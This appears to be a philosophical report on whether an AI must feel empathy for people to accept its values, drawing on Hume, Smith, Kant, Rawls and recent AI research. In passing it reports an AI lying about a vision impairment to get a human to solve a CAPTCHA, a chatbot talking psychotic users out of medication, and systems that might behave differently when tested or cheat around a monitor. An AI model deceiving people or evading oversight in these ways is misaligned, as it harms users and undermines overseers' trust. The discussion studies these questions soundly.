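# Whether an AI needs empathy for people to accept its values

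## What it means for an AI to have empathy and for people to accept its values

Computer systems help decide who receives a donated kidney, who gets a loan and which defendants a court regards as dangerous. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether such a system must feel something for the people it affects before those people can see its values as like their own and accept them. The disagreement continues an older one about human morality. David Hume and Adam Smith gave a central role to people's ability to share each other's feelings, while philosophers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant gave that role to reason. The current debate also draws on recent experiments on how people respond when machines make moral decisions.

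Suppose a parole board consults three AI systems about one prisoner. He has served twelve years of a twenty-year sentence for armed robbery, and the shop assistant he threatened has sent the board a statement. All three recommend supervised release with a ban on contacting her, but for different reasons.

The calculating system estimates how likely the man is to offend again and how much harm that would do. It weighs this and the assistant's loss of peace of mind against the benefits to him, his family and the public, and favours release. The rule system checks the conditions for parole: a minimum term, three years without a disciplinary offence, and a completed course of treatment. He meets them, so it concludes that he should go free on the same terms as anyone else who does. The narrative system describes a man who heard of his mother's death from a prison chaplain and has spent the years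 since trying to become someone she would have recognised, and a woman who gave up her evening shifts and still looks up whenever the shop door opens.

Many people would say the narrative system has something the other two lack, but it is harder to say what. It might understand the people better, feel something for them, or care what happens to them. Or it might only write in a way that makes a reader feel these things.

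Parts of the example are already real. Under a 2024 law, a computerised risk score called TIGER can bar a Louisiana prisoner from asking for parole. In 2025, reporters at ProPublica and Verite News described the case of Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and enrolled in drug treatment. The score does not count these efforts and is based mostly on facts that a prisoner cannot change, such as his age at first arrest. It rated Alexander a moderate risk, so he lost his parole hearing. In 2021 the board had unanimously paroled Alonzo Allen, who had the same score and a similar record, after a warden told it how hard Allen had worked. AI has a smaller role in Britain, where the National Audit Office found that a tool named Justice Transcribe was speeding up the probation service's decisions on early release,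 according to The National's *UK government early prisoner release scheme boosted by AI* (2026).

### Three things called empathy

The psychologist Edward Titchener introduced the word "empathy" into English in 1909 as a translation of the German *Einfühlung*, "feeling into". The word now covers many phenomena, and the psychologist Daniel Batson distinguished eight of them in *These Things Called Empathy*. Zaki's simpler division in *The War for Kindness* is enough here: thinking about what others feel, sharing it, and caring about it.

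Cognitive empathy is working out what another being thinks or feels, without necessarily feeling anything oneself. Affective empathy is feeling something like what another being feels because that being feels it. Empathic concern, which philosophers often call sympathy, is caring about another's welfare and wanting to help, whether or not one shares the feeling.

A person can have one of these without the others. A lawyer at the parole hearing might read the shop assistant accurately, see that a question about the door will make her falter, and ask it for that reason. He has only cognitive empathy. An official who learns from the case file that she is in danger may fight for the contact ban without sharing her fear or imagining her state of mind in detail. This official has only concern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* allows that a detached recognition that someone is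 in need might be enough for concern.

Affective empathy is harder to isolate. A board member who hears the woman's voice shake may feel afraid with her but misjudge what she is afraid of. The fear may become so unpleasant that the board member only wants the hearing to end, a self-centred state that psychologists call personal distress. But to empathise, the board member must at least be aware that the fear comes from the woman. Someone who only catches the mood of the room is experiencing emotional contagion, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes from empathy. So affective empathy seems to require some understanding, though not much accuracy, and it need not lead to concern.

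Psychologists also disagree about how closely an empathic person's feeling must match the other person's. Martin Hoffman, who studied how empathy develops in children, would say an adult is empathizing if they feel sad watching a child play happily, unaware that it has a serious illness. For Hoffman, it is enough that the sadness fits the child's situation better than the adult's own.

The three AI systems look more alike when we apply these distinctions to them. If the narrative system's descriptions are accurate, it has shown cognitive empathy. The calculating system needs some too, since it must estimate how frightened the assistant is before it can put a number on her peace of mind. Only the rule system needs none. We can't tell from the three recommendations whether any system has affective empathy, because a system could produce the sentence about the shop door without feeling anything.

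Empathic concern is harder to classify. If caring about people means giving weight to their welfare and acting accordingly, both the calculating system and the narrative one may qualify. If it requires feeling moved, concern is as hard to observe as shared fear. Guilt and compassion are ambiguous in the same way. Along with empathy, they fall under affective capacity, which is any capacity to feel or to be moved by emotion.

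Empathy of any kind also doesn't determine what someone decides. In a later Louisiana case that ProPublica reported, Jessie Soileau begged the board to release her son Ray, who was serving fourteen years for punching her in the eye and fighting the police who came for him. Four of the five members voted to release him. The fifth, Carolyn Stapleton, told him that his mother needed him but not "that kind of help", and her vote was enough to keep him in prison. Stapleton evidently understood what his mother wanted, and may well have refused out of concern for her.

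### Three kinds of moral reasoning

The three systems differ visibly in how they reason. The calculating system uses utilitarian reasoning, which judges an act by whether it produces the most welfare overall, counting everyone equally. It gives the shop assistant's fear the same weight as an equal fear in a stranger. Its recommendation would change if the figures changed, and it would keep a harmless man in prison if doing so deterred enough robberies.

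Deontological reasoning judges an act by duties, rights and prohibitions that can hold even when breaking them would do more good. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, call such restrictions constraints and note disagreement about whether they may ever be broken. Roman Catholic moral theology has traditionally held that one may never intentionally kill an innocent person, while other deontologists would allow a constraint to be broken to avoid a catastrophe. In deontological terms, a prisoner who has met the terms for release may have a claim to it, which the board cannot cancel merely because keeping him in prison would frighten other robbers.

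However, applying a rule does not by itself make reasoning deontological. The Louisiana cut-off is also a rule, but the senator who wrote the bill justified it by its expected results, saying it would make the system run more efficiently. The rule system in the example reasons deontologically only if it treats the parole conditions as something the board owes the prisoner.

Care-based reasoning judges an act by considering the needs, relationships and circumstances of the particular people involved. It dates as a distinct moral theory to the 1980s, when the psychologist Carol Gilligan and the philosopher Nel Noddings described a "voice of care" alongside the "justice perspective" of theories about rights. Kwan's *Care Ethics* suggests that someone who looks after a friend in order to increase total happiness, or to respect everyone's rights, seems to have missed the point. The narrative system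 uses care-based reasoning, or at least writes as if it does.

Care ethicists connect this kind of reasoning with emotion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* places the theory in the sentimentalist tradition, which rests moral judgement on feeling, and gives emotion a proper role in moral deliberation. But a style of reasoning is different from a capacity to feel. A judge can be moved to tears while applying a rule, and a social worker can write a report full of attention to two damaged lives while feeling only tired. If people prefer the narrative system, they may be responding to the kind of reasons it gives or to a feeling they suppose lies behind those reasons. An experiment has to vary the two separately to tell which.

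### Perceived agency and perceived experience

The usual vocabulary for describing what people suppose about a system's mind comes from Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*. They collected 2,399 online surveys in which people compared thirteen characters, two at a time, on a mental capacity such as feeling pain. The characters included a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. The researchers found two groups of capacities whose ratings rose and fell together across the characters.

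The Experience group included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and joy, while the Agency group included self-control, planning, memory and thought. Perceived experience is therefore how far people believe an entity can feel, and perceived agency is how far they believe it can think, plan and act on its intentions. People rated God high on agency and low on experience. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo, 2022) summarises earlier work showing that people typically rate machines as middling on agency and low on experience.

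"Emotion recognition" and "morality" both grouped with Agency, which one might not expect. People seem to associate cognitive empathy and the capacity for morality with thinking, and affective empathy with feeling. But the respondents were comparing babies, frogs and God, and nobody asked them whose moral decisions they would accept, so the result doesn't show that ordinary people are happy with an unfeeling moral judge. The division into two is also open to dispute. A later paper, whose abstract Bownds (2017) reproduced on his blog, reported four studies that found three components, called body, heart and mind, each mixing elements of experience and agency.

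Both dimensions describe how an observer sees the system. If the narrative system's prose persuades the parole board that the system feels for the shop assistant, its perceived experience increases even though the system itself has not changed.

### Four questions that are easy to confuse

The claim that an AI needs empathy for people to accept its values can be about any of four questions. The first is whether a system without feeling can have moral values at all, or can only speak and decide as if it had them. The second is whether people do accept its judgements, and the third is whether they have good reason to. The fourth is whether a system that behaves well now would still do so in unfamiliar cases, under pressure, or when nobody is checking.

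In this report, "acceptance" means that people trust, permit or follow a system's moral judgements, as measured in studies. "Acceptability" means that people have good reason to accept those judgements, whether or not they do.

People may reject an AI that is acceptable or accept one that is not. *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2024) reviews a German survey whose respondents believed that human experts are wrong 20 to 30 per cent of the time when they predict reoffending or credit default. Experts probably err more often than that, yet the same respondents wanted a machine to err in fewer than 10 per cent of cases. People with that standard could reject a system that would make fewer mistakes than the experts do. Some American courts, meanwhile, adopted a risk tool called COMPAS, and a 2016 ProPublica analysis then found that its mistakes tended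 to favour white defendants and count against black ones, although the number of mistakes was the same for both groups. Neither example depends on whether the machine could feel.

What people accept may still matter in deciding what is acceptable. Bonnefon and colleagues suggest comparing the views of experts with those of the public. When experts agree and the public is divided, policymakers should probably follow the experts and explain why. When experts reasonably disagree, a public consensus might settle the matter, provided it persists when the question is asked in different ways and does not rest on prejudice. Deciding is hardest when a public consensus contradicts an expert consensus, though research may show that the public's view comes from bias.

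Whether a system has values is a separate question from whether people have good reason to follow it and whether they trust it. People can have good reason to follow a device that has no values, if its record is good enough. Its lack of feeling may even count in its favour. Tragic choices take an emotional toll on human decision-makers, and Bonnefon and colleagues describe an argument for handing such choices to machines because machines do not suffer. A sincere bigot has moral values, but nobody has reason to defer to him. Even if philosophers established that the narrative system had values of its own, the shop assistant might still distrust it, because she responds to what she perceives and not to the proof.

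None of this ensures that a system will keep behaving well. A board may have excellent reasons to trust a system on the kinds of cases it has seen but none to trust it on a new kind. A system can also be consistent without having values, since the TIGER formula, if left unchanged, will assess next year's prisoners exactly as it assesses this year's. Hoffman held that stable moral agency in humans depends on empathy, because people need some psychological motive to act on their principles. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry contrasts his view with evidence that people empathise more readily with those who are close, attractive or similar to them. In Batson's experiments, people who had come to sympathise with one patient tended to give that patient unfairly high priority for treatment. Professional helpers also suffer from compassion fatigue. Empathy may therefore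 make human conduct more stable, but it can also bias it or wear out, and how much of this would apply to a machine is an open question.

There are three competing positions on these questions. The most demanding is that an AI must have some capacity for feeling before it can share human values. The second is that sound moral reasoning is enough, with or without feeling. The third is that it is enough if people believe the AI feels, or if it has internal states that affect its behaviour as emotions do. Someone can consistently hold more than one of these positions if each answers a different question. For example, they could think that only a feeling being can have moral values and also that most parole boards would accept an AI that imitates feeling well.

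## The case that an AI must feel in order to share human values

The most demanding position is that an AI must be able to feel. The best arguments for it come from Hume and Smith, who made them about people in the eighteenth century, and recent authors have extended them to machines.

### Hume on what reason cannot do

Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) contains two easily confused arguments, one of which is about action. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume divides reasoning into demonstration, as in arithmetic, and reasoning about causes and effects. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay what he owes, and he would not act on the total if he didn't care about his debts. Nor would he act on knowing that one thing causes another if he were indifferent to both. Reasoning can show a person how to get something, or that the thing does not exist, but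 the impulse to act has to come from a desire or aversion, which Hume calls a passion. Only a contrary impulse can oppose a passion, so he concludes that reason alone cannot restrain one either. A passion also doesn't describe anything, so it can't be false. Hume therefore finds nothing contrary to reason in preferring "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger".

The other argument, from Hume's *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, is about moral judgement. Hume observes that moral opinions affect behaviour, since people hold back from acts they think unjust. If morals move people and reason alone cannot, morals do not come from reason alone. His first case is a sapling that overtops and kills its parent oak. It stands in the same relation to the oak as a murderer to the parent he kills, yet nobody blames the sapling. Hume anticipates the reply that the sapling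 has no will, and answers that a will is only a different cause of the same relation. Many readers will think the murderer's intention is part of what they are judging. His second case, a deliberate murder, is harder to dismiss. We can find motives, intentions and thoughts in the murder, but Hume says we won't find its wrongness until we look inward and notice our own disapproval.

The calculating system from the parole example can work out that release would do less harm than eight more years in prison. On Hume's account, this finding does not favour release until something makes the harm matter. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume says that a person whose "cold insensibility" leaves them unaffected by human happiness or misery must be equally indifferent to virtue and vice.

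Scholars dispute what Hume meant by these claims and how he argued for them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*. *Hume's Ethics* (2023) suggests that he gave the famous arguments less prominence in the later *Enquiry* because he had come to see some of them as defective. Someone could also accept one of the two arguments without the other, for example by agreeing that reason alone motivates nobody to act while still thinking that reason can discover what is right.

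### Smith on approval as shared feeling

Smith argues in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) that we come to feel for other people by imagining ourselves in their place. We cannot directly feel the pain of a man on the rack, but when we imagine it as our own, we feel a weaker version of it. Smith uses "sympathy" for fellow-feeling with any passion, so he means something closer to affective empathy than to the concern that philosophers now often call sympathy.

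Smith argues that sympathy depends more on the other person's situation than on the emotion they display. We blush for a man too brazen to be embarrassed. A mother listening to her sick baby suffers from fears about its future that the baby cannot have. When we see a furious man and don't know what provoked him, we tend to side with the people he is threatening.

Smith then says that approving of someone's feeling as suited to its cause is the same as observing that we entirely share it. He compares this with opinions, where approving of a conclusion means being convinced of it too. If he is right, a system without feelings cannot approve of the shop assistant's fear as reasonable and can only predict that people would.

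Smith argues that our approval of a joke rests on sympathy even when we are in too grave a mood to laugh, because we know from experience what usually makes us laugh. A language model has also learned what usually makes people laugh or grieve, from vast amounts of human writing, but if it has no feelings, it lacks the listener's own experience of laughing.

The same account suggests why people might want a machine to feel. Smith says we forgive friends who take little interest in the favours we have received but "lose all patience" if they seem indifferent to our injuries. The shop assistant might lose patience with a system that recorded the robbery as one input among many. This is a plausible prediction about acceptance, although Smith was describing friends, and we expect more from friends than from officials.

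Sympathy is partial, so Smith also asks us to judge our conduct as an impartial spectator would. Tomczak (2023), in *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator*, describes this as checking that our idea of what others feel matches what they feel, and that neither ignorance nor self-interest has misled us. The spectator is an imagined person with feelings, but in Smith's account good conduct also needs something to correct feeling. He imagines a European who sleeps soundly after hearing that an earthquake has swallowed China, but who would lie awake if he were going to lose his little finger the next day. The man would still not sacrifice millions of strangers to save the finger. Smith says that reason, principle and conscience hold him back, because his feeling for the strangers is too weak to do so.

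Tomczak asks whether an AI could help with that correction. A person's inner spectator knows only what that person knows and tends to share the prejudices of their society. An AI that had learned from many societies might offer a wider view, though it might also repeat the prejudices in its data. Tomczak says a spectator must understand emotions as well as follow rules, because there is no true sympathy without that understanding. It isn't clear whether understanding emotions means recognising them or having them. Tomczak would use the AI as an additional, "dispassionate" check and leave responsibility with people. Such an adviser could be useful without sharing anyone's values.

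### The comparison with psychopaths

The argument about machines is roughly that an agent must be disposed to feel something about cruelty to judge that it is wrong, and not merely know that people call it wrong. On this view, a system that only follows rules has no such disposition. It resembles a psychopath who knows the rules but doesn't care about them, so it will behave well only while the rules cover the case and something else gives it a reason to follow them.

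A system can fail because it overlooks something important or because it lacks the motive to act on what it knows. Suppose the prisoner meets every condition for parole, but because of dementia he can't remember that he must not contact the shop assistant. The conditions don't mention dementia, so the rule system recommends release, whereas someone who cared about the shop assistant would probably see the problem. Now suppose that developers train a system to make recommendations that the board will agree with. If the board is prejudiced, the system will learn to make prejudiced recommendations, even if it can explain why the prejudice is unfair.

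In *Cross Fertilizing Empathy from Brain to Machine as a Value Alignment Strategy*, Gonier, Adduci and LoCascio (2021) argue that moral decisions require empathy and that "All machines by default are psychopaths." They imagine an AI which calculates that humanity has a 60 per cent chance of extinction if its population keeps growing at the current rate. The AI releases a virus that will infect everyone and sterilise half of them. A utilitarian calculation might support this, yet many people would find it abhorrent. The paper suggests that they would reach this opinion by thinking of themselves, their families and their society, without any theory of autonomy.

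People may well react that way. But the AI could have rejected the plan because nobody had consented to it, without feeling anything. The paper also requires less than its slogan suggests. At a minimum, a machine must accurately understand how actions affect other people's emotional states. This is cognitive empathy, which a skilled manipulator has. The authors also suspect that the only feasible test would be a practical comparison of how well machines and ordinary people empathise. A sufficiently skilled psychopath might pass it.

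Stewart (2024) argues in *The human biological advantage over AI* that an AI must feel in order to share human values. We know murder is wrong, on this view, because we have bodies that feel pain, fear and loss, which the central nervous system makes possible. An AI might act lovingly because it had calculated that this served its goals, but it could abandon the strategy "in a single processing cycle" if the calculation changed. Stewart compares this to psychopaths, who imitate empathy to win a victim's trust. The paper's examples include an AI system that needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs, and claimed to have a vision impairment when the person asked whether it was a robot.

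The example shows that a system can deceive someone to reach a goal, but people with healthy nervous systems do that too. The worry about sudden change is more serious, but it is about how easily software can be rewritten. The same rewrite could remove an AI's compassion, while an unfeeling AI would keep its aims if developers found a way to protect them from change.

Stewart also claims that nobody can manufacture or simulate a nervous system, so even a conscious AI would fall short. Stewart argues that the evolution behind human ethics is too complex to reproduce, because doing so would take a computer at least as large as the solar system and several hundred million years. That would rule out artificial feeling only if a machine had to repeat the whole process in order to feel, and Stewart doesn't show that it must.

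A further problem with the comparison is that psychopaths want things. One who cheats a widow out of her savings lacks concern for her, but he also wants the money. A machine with no feelings would have no greed or spite either, and if Hume is right that only passions move anyone, it would do nothing. Actual AI systems do act, because their developers have trained them towards certain results. Whether they are dangerous depends on what those results are and on what the training has produced. Still, the comparison is right that fluent talk about morality does not show that concern for people is part of what moves a system.

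### Attempts to build empathy into machines

Some researchers accept the danger that Stewart describes but think engineers could supply what is missing. In *Science Robotics* in 2023, Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues proposed giving machines something like vulnerability to harm as a basis for empathy. Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio had made a related suggestion in 2019. According to Wyrick's *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025), they suggested that a machine that had to keep a "virtual body" within safe limits would gain a form of vulnerability and self-preservation.

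A vulnerable machine would have something to lose, which might help it represent what other beings can lose. But vulnerability leads first to self-protection. A machine that feared damage might treat people as threats, so its designers would also have to connect harm to itself with harm to others.

Wyrick looked for a connection like this in small artificial neural networks. Mirror neurons inspired the work. These brain cells fire both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another perform it, and some scientists think they contribute to empathy. Wyrick built a simple game in which two characters, Frog and Toad, move across a strip of ground 32 spaces wide. Each can hop, leap five spaces, jump for flies or give the other some energy. Rough ground drains their energy, and a character with none left is stuck until it catches a fly or the other helps. The ground scrolls only if both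 keep moving, so helping a stuck partner also benefits the helper.

Random play produced about six million game positions. Wyrick wrote a function that labelled each position with roughly the best move for Frog and trained networks to predict the labels. The study covered 50 network configurations and more than 3,500 snapshots taken during training.

To measure mirroring, Wyrick recorded how much each artificial neuron's average activity rose when only Frog was in distress, and how much it rose when only Toad was. The neuron's score is the smaller of the two rises. For example, a neuron whose activity rises by 0.05 for Frog and 0.01 for Toad scores 0.01. The network's mirroring index is the average of all its neurons' scores.

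One network chose the labelled move in 92 per cent of 100,000 test positions. Four of the seventeen neurons in its first layer behaved like mirror neurons. Compared with when neither character was in distress, one of the four was at least nine times as active when Frog was and more than eight times as active when Toad was. Of the four possible moves, the strongest connections from these mirror-like neurons led mainly to the leap, which Wyrick interprets as self-preservation. One route to the helping move bypassed them and relied on neurons that responded mainly to Toad's distress. The other route combined both kinds of neuron, and Wyrick calls it a functional basis for affective empathy. Even in that route, the largest single input came from a neuron that responded differently to the two characters.

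This is far from felt empathy, and Wyrick says the network has no agency, identity or awareness of others. "Distress" is the number 9 in a row of digits. The same number stands for either character's distress, so a neuron that detected a 9 anywhere in the row would count as mirror-like. A better test of whether mirroring produces help would be to switch off the mirror-like neurons and see whether the network helped less. The game also can't show what the network would do if helping brought it no benefit, the situation the psychopath argument is about.

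A network can use some of the same machinery to represent its own character's trouble and another's. This overlap can lead it to protect its own character as easily as to help the other, and the self-protective response resembles personal distress in people. The overlap was strongest early in training and declined as the network got better at choosing moves, so good play did not depend on having more of it.

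Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has proposed building concern for people into AI more directly. At the Ai4 conference in August 2025, he argued that people won't be able to keep AI systems submissive once the systems are much more intelligent than they are. The only example he could find of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother. He therefore wanted developers to give AI "maternal instincts", though he admitted he didn't know how. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, disagreed and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought Hinton's idea resembled his own proposal to hard-wire AI to pursue only the goals people set, within guardrails that would include empathy and submission to humans.

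Li raises a real difficulty, because a baby has no say in how its mother looks after it. Concern can override what people want, as it may have when Carolyn Stapleton refused Jessie Soileau's plea for her son's release. But Hinton's proposal doesn't require a machine to feel what people feel. The mother in Smith's example doesn't share her baby's state of mind, and her fear for its future is a large part of why she protects it.

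### Whether every moral agent must feel

Most of this evidence concerns how humans become moral. The weakest step in the case is the generalization from humans to every possible moral agent, and Hume himself gives a reason to doubt it. He argued against philosophers who thought that moral truths must govern every rational mind, replying that it is "one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it". His opponents would have to prove that the two go together in every well-disposed mind, however different those minds are otherwise. He thought that only experience could show such a connection, and that we should not extend it beyond our experience. The same caution should apply to the claim that only feeling can connect a mind to morality, because our experience of moral agents is almost entirely of humans.

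Elsewhere Hume explains sympathy by the similarity of human minds, which he compares to strings wound to the same tension. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI would pick up human concerns just by being around people, but it doesn't show that an AI couldn't acquire them in another way.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares separate knowledge from motivation in much the same way. *Wouldn’t AI recognize our intrinsic moral worth?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that ChatGPT seems to understand that people with psychosis should take their medication, yet it has talked such people out of taking it. It also points out that learning about evolution doesn't make people want to donate to every sperm or egg bank they can. If this is right, teaching an AI more ethics will not be enough, and its developers must somehow give it a motive to act on what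 it knows. But any mind needs such a motive, and they do not argue here that it has to be a feeling.

Hume's account of motivation leaves room for doubt about this too. He describes "calm" passions, which cause so little disturbance that people mistake them for reason, and which we know more by their effects than by how they feel. His examples include benevolence and kindness to children, the second of which is convenient for Hinton. If a calm passion moves us because it steadily directs what we do, a machine might have a state that did the same without feeling anything. Wyrick's network already chooses to help Toad because training adjusted its connections, and we don't need to suppose that it pities him. A defender of the feeling requirement can reply that a calm passion is still felt, if only faintly, but would then have to explain what the faint feeling adds to a state that already directs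 what we do.

The best argument for this view is probably that feeling adds understanding. Stewart quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who argues that nobody can understand what it means to inflict pain without having experienced it. A person who has never broken a leg can extrapolate from other injuries, but an unfeeling AI would have no experience of pain to extrapolate from. It might know everything people have written about pain and still not understand why pain is bad. Its belief that cruelty is wrong would then come from what people have said, not from its own understanding.

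Giving the AI stronger motives would not solve this problem. If Véliz is right, there is a good case that an unfeeling AI could not fully share our values, even if it always acted on them. But the shop assistant also needs to know whether the system will keep protecting her in situations the rules don't mention. A belief taken from others might guide the system there as reliably as one based on its own experience.

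## The case that moral reasoning without feeling is enough

Immanuel Kant thought that feelings were too changeable to support morality. In his *Groundwork for the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), he imagines a man who has always enjoyed helping people. Then a sorrow of his own absorbs him so completely that other people's troubles no longer move him, though he still has the means to help. He tears himself out of this "dead insensibility" and helps anyway, simply because it is his duty. Kant says this is the first time the man's helping has genuine moral worth.

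### What Kant's example shows

Kant also describes a shopkeeper who charges a child the same price as anyone else because honesty is good for business. The child gets a fair price only as long as honesty pays. Kant thinks that someone who helps people for the pleasure of it deserves praise and encouragement, but this help has a similar weakness, because grief can take the pleasure away. He calls conduct that merely happens to agree with the moral law "chancy and unstable". Stewart feared that an unfeeling AI would stop acting lovingly as soon as its calculations changed, and Kant had much the same fear about people who act lovingly because they feel like it.

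Kant held that moral laws apply to every rational being. The command not to lie applies not only to humans, so its basis can't be anything peculiar to human nature, such as our tendency to sympathise. If he is right, a machine that could grasp a moral law and act on it might lack nothing essential to morality.

But the grieving man isn't much like a machine, because he is suffering and so knows what suffering is. He has also spent years sympathising with people and has presumably learned from this what hurts them and what helps. Kant adds another man who is cold by temperament and indifferent to other people's pain, perhaps because he bears his own so patiently. This man can do good from duty too, but both men know pain from experience, and Véliz was worried about a mind that doesn't.

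Kant doesn't exclude feeling entirely, either. The grieving man acts out of respect for the moral law, and Kant admits in a footnote that respect is a feeling, though he insists it is a special one that reason produces when we recognise the law. A follower of Hume would say that respect is just another calm passion, and that the man wouldn't have acted without it. A follower of Kant could answer that recognising the law moves the man to act and the feeling only accompanies it, in which case a machine might manage without the feeling. The example fits both views, since the man both recognises the law and feels respect for it.

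### Rawls's two moral powers

*Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) gets around this dispute by asking what a sense of justice is for. It starts from the work of John Rawls, an American political philosopher whom Kant influenced deeply. Rawls wanted principles of justice that citizens could share even though they disagreed about religion and philosophy. He needed a description of a person that all of them could accept, so he avoided controversial claims about the mind or the soul.

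Rawls counts someone as a full and equal member of society if they have two "moral powers". One is a capacity for a sense of justice, which means understanding fair principles of cooperation, applying them, and normally being moved by a desire to act on them. The other is a capacity for a conception of the good, which means forming, revising and pursuing an idea of what makes one's own life worthwhile. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that an AI with no experience of any kind could have both. They don't think any current system does, and they expect that developers would have to build the powers in deliberately.

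It is easier to explain how a system without feelings could understand and apply principles of justice than how it could desire to act on them. We could test whether it recognizes that a parole rule denies one group a liberty that others enjoy, and it would not obviously need feelings to pass. But Rawls says that a just person acts from the principles of justice and not merely in accordance with them, and a natural objection is that a being without feelings can't desire anything.

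Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's quick reply is that philosophers disagree about what a desire is. On some theories, wanting a prisoner to go free includes being disposed to feel pleased when he does. On others, it only means being disposed to bring about his release, which an unfeeling system could be. Rawls's account is supposed to be neutral in such disputes, so nobody can use a contested theory of desire to exclude machines. But Howells-Whitaker and Lazar admit that stopping there would be "too cute by half", because Rawls may have taken feeling for granted.

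Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask why Rawls wanted citizens to act from justice at all. He was worried about people who keep to fair terms while it suits them and abandon them when the balance of power shifts. Such people are dangerous because their cooperation won't last, whatever they feel while it does. On this reading, a system acts from justice if it would keep to the principles in the full range of situations it might meet, including those where breaking them would benefit it. A tester could place a system in a simulated majority and then in a minority, and see whether its conduct changed. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar acknowledge that a sophisticated system might recognise the test and behave differently because of it.

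A sense of justice may involve more than the reliability that the shop assistant wants. The authors think several mechanisms could take the place of felt motives, including a monitor that intercepts a system's proposed actions when they break the principles. But we don't say a man has a sense of justice if he stays honest only because of the electronic tag on his ankle, even if the tag never fails. The authors could answer that the monitor, unlike the tag, is part of what it controls. But then a system could have a sense of justice while the rest of the system, apart from the monitor, was constantly trying to cheat.

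The conception of the good raises a similar difficulty. A critic could say that nothing is good for an unfeeling AI, just as showing a profit isn't good for a spreadsheet. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply with the case of an artist who is devoted to her work and unconcerned with her own happiness. Her life can still go well or badly by her own standards, and an AI devoted to scientific research could succeed or fail in the same way. Rawls mentions affection for other people, but they think a steady disposition to give weight to others' welfare for its own sake, which is empathic concern in its less demanding sense, would serve the same purpose.

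A critic might insist that the AI would still feel nothing when it succeeded. One reply is that a goal can fit an agent's other values without causing any feeling. Another is that it is paternalistic to tell an agent that has chosen its own ends that those ends can't be good for it.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar question the objection that a machine could only imitate understanding or desire. They compare it to insisting that only wine from Champagne is the real thing, and they ask what the real thing would add. Suppose unfeeling systems had worked alongside people, scrupulously observed the principles of justice and helped to produce the society's wealth. The authors think we could not justify to those systems denying them a share on the grounds that they felt nothing.

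That argument is about what people would owe to such machines, and is less relevant to whether people could accept the machines' values. Rawls's citizens have both moral powers and still disagree about how to live. An AI with its own conception of the good would have its own aims, which the shop assistant might reasonably find alarming, but it would share her commitment to fair terms. That may be enough for a parole board, since we ask its members to be fair, not to agree with us about what makes life worth living. Some proposals for aligning AI involve finding fair principles for a similar reason.

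### Whether the principles are the system's own

In *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026), Shang Lu asks when an AI would have an ethics of its own and not just its designers' ethics. Lu answers that it would need moral reasoning, which includes working out which principles to follow as well as applying them; moral intentionality, which is intending to do what those principles require; and moral reflection, which is revising the principles when they turn out to be inconsistent. A system that behaved well only because it was monitored would not meet these requirements.

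The rule system in the parole example has none of these, because it applies conditions that someone else wrote. To qualify, it would have to work out for itself what a prisoner should do to earn release and commit to acting on the answer. It would also have to reconsider if it found that its principles led it to treat two similar prisoners differently.

Lu defines each capacity by what it does, so a machine could have it without human feelings. For example, people can intend to keep a promise they have little desire to keep, which suggests that an intention is more like a settled plan than a feeling. Lu leaves open whether full moral responsibility requires consciousness.

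Lu supports the account by comparing two game-playing machines. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, observers attributed its success to massive computation and rules that people had given it. AlphaGo, which Google DeepMind built to play the board game Go, learned partly from human games, and its successors learned by playing against themselves. Professionals began to study the new moves these systems found, and many people said AlphaGo understood Go better than they did. Lu thinks we could have similar grounds for crediting an AI with its own morality if it developed new principles, applied them to new cases and taught people something.

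But a strange move in Go is good if it keeps winning, because players agree on how to decide who has won. There is no agreed test for whether a new moral principle is an insight or a mistake. A principle's novelty could therefore show that it is the system's own without giving anyone a reason to accept it. Lu expects that an AI's ethics might differ from ours, and that people might take its strict consistency for a lack of moral capacity.

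Lu also criticizes systems that learn from rewards. Lu says a military drone is not engaging in moral reflection if it gets better at sparing medics because its training rewards it for doing so. But AlphaGo's training also rewarded it for winning, so learning from rewards can't disqualify the drone. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out that upbringing shapes people's values too, and they put more weight on whether an agent can revise what it has learned. That seems the better test. A drone that could ask whether it should also spare the wounded would be closer to having an ethics of its own, however it had first learned to spare medics.

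### The case against empathy

Kant objected that sympathy can fail us. The psychologist Paul Bloom, in his book *Against Empathy* (2016), and the philosopher Jesse Prinz argue that empathy often misleads us even when it works. As Peterson (2017) summarises their view, we should resist the pull of empathy so that we can follow moral principles.

In the article *Against Empathy*, Prinz (2011) argues that people don't need affective empathy to make moral judgements. A shop assistant is presumably terrified during a robbery, but someone who hears about it and condemns the robber feels angry with him, which is a different emotion. The victim of a pickpocket may not have noticed the theft, so she has no distress for anyone to share, but we still condemn the thief. We also don't have to picture a tax evader's victims to think that tax evasion is wrong. Prinz doubts that children need empathy to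 learn right from wrong, since punishment can teach them. He notes that some autistic children learn moral rules, although the evidence about their empathy is mixed.

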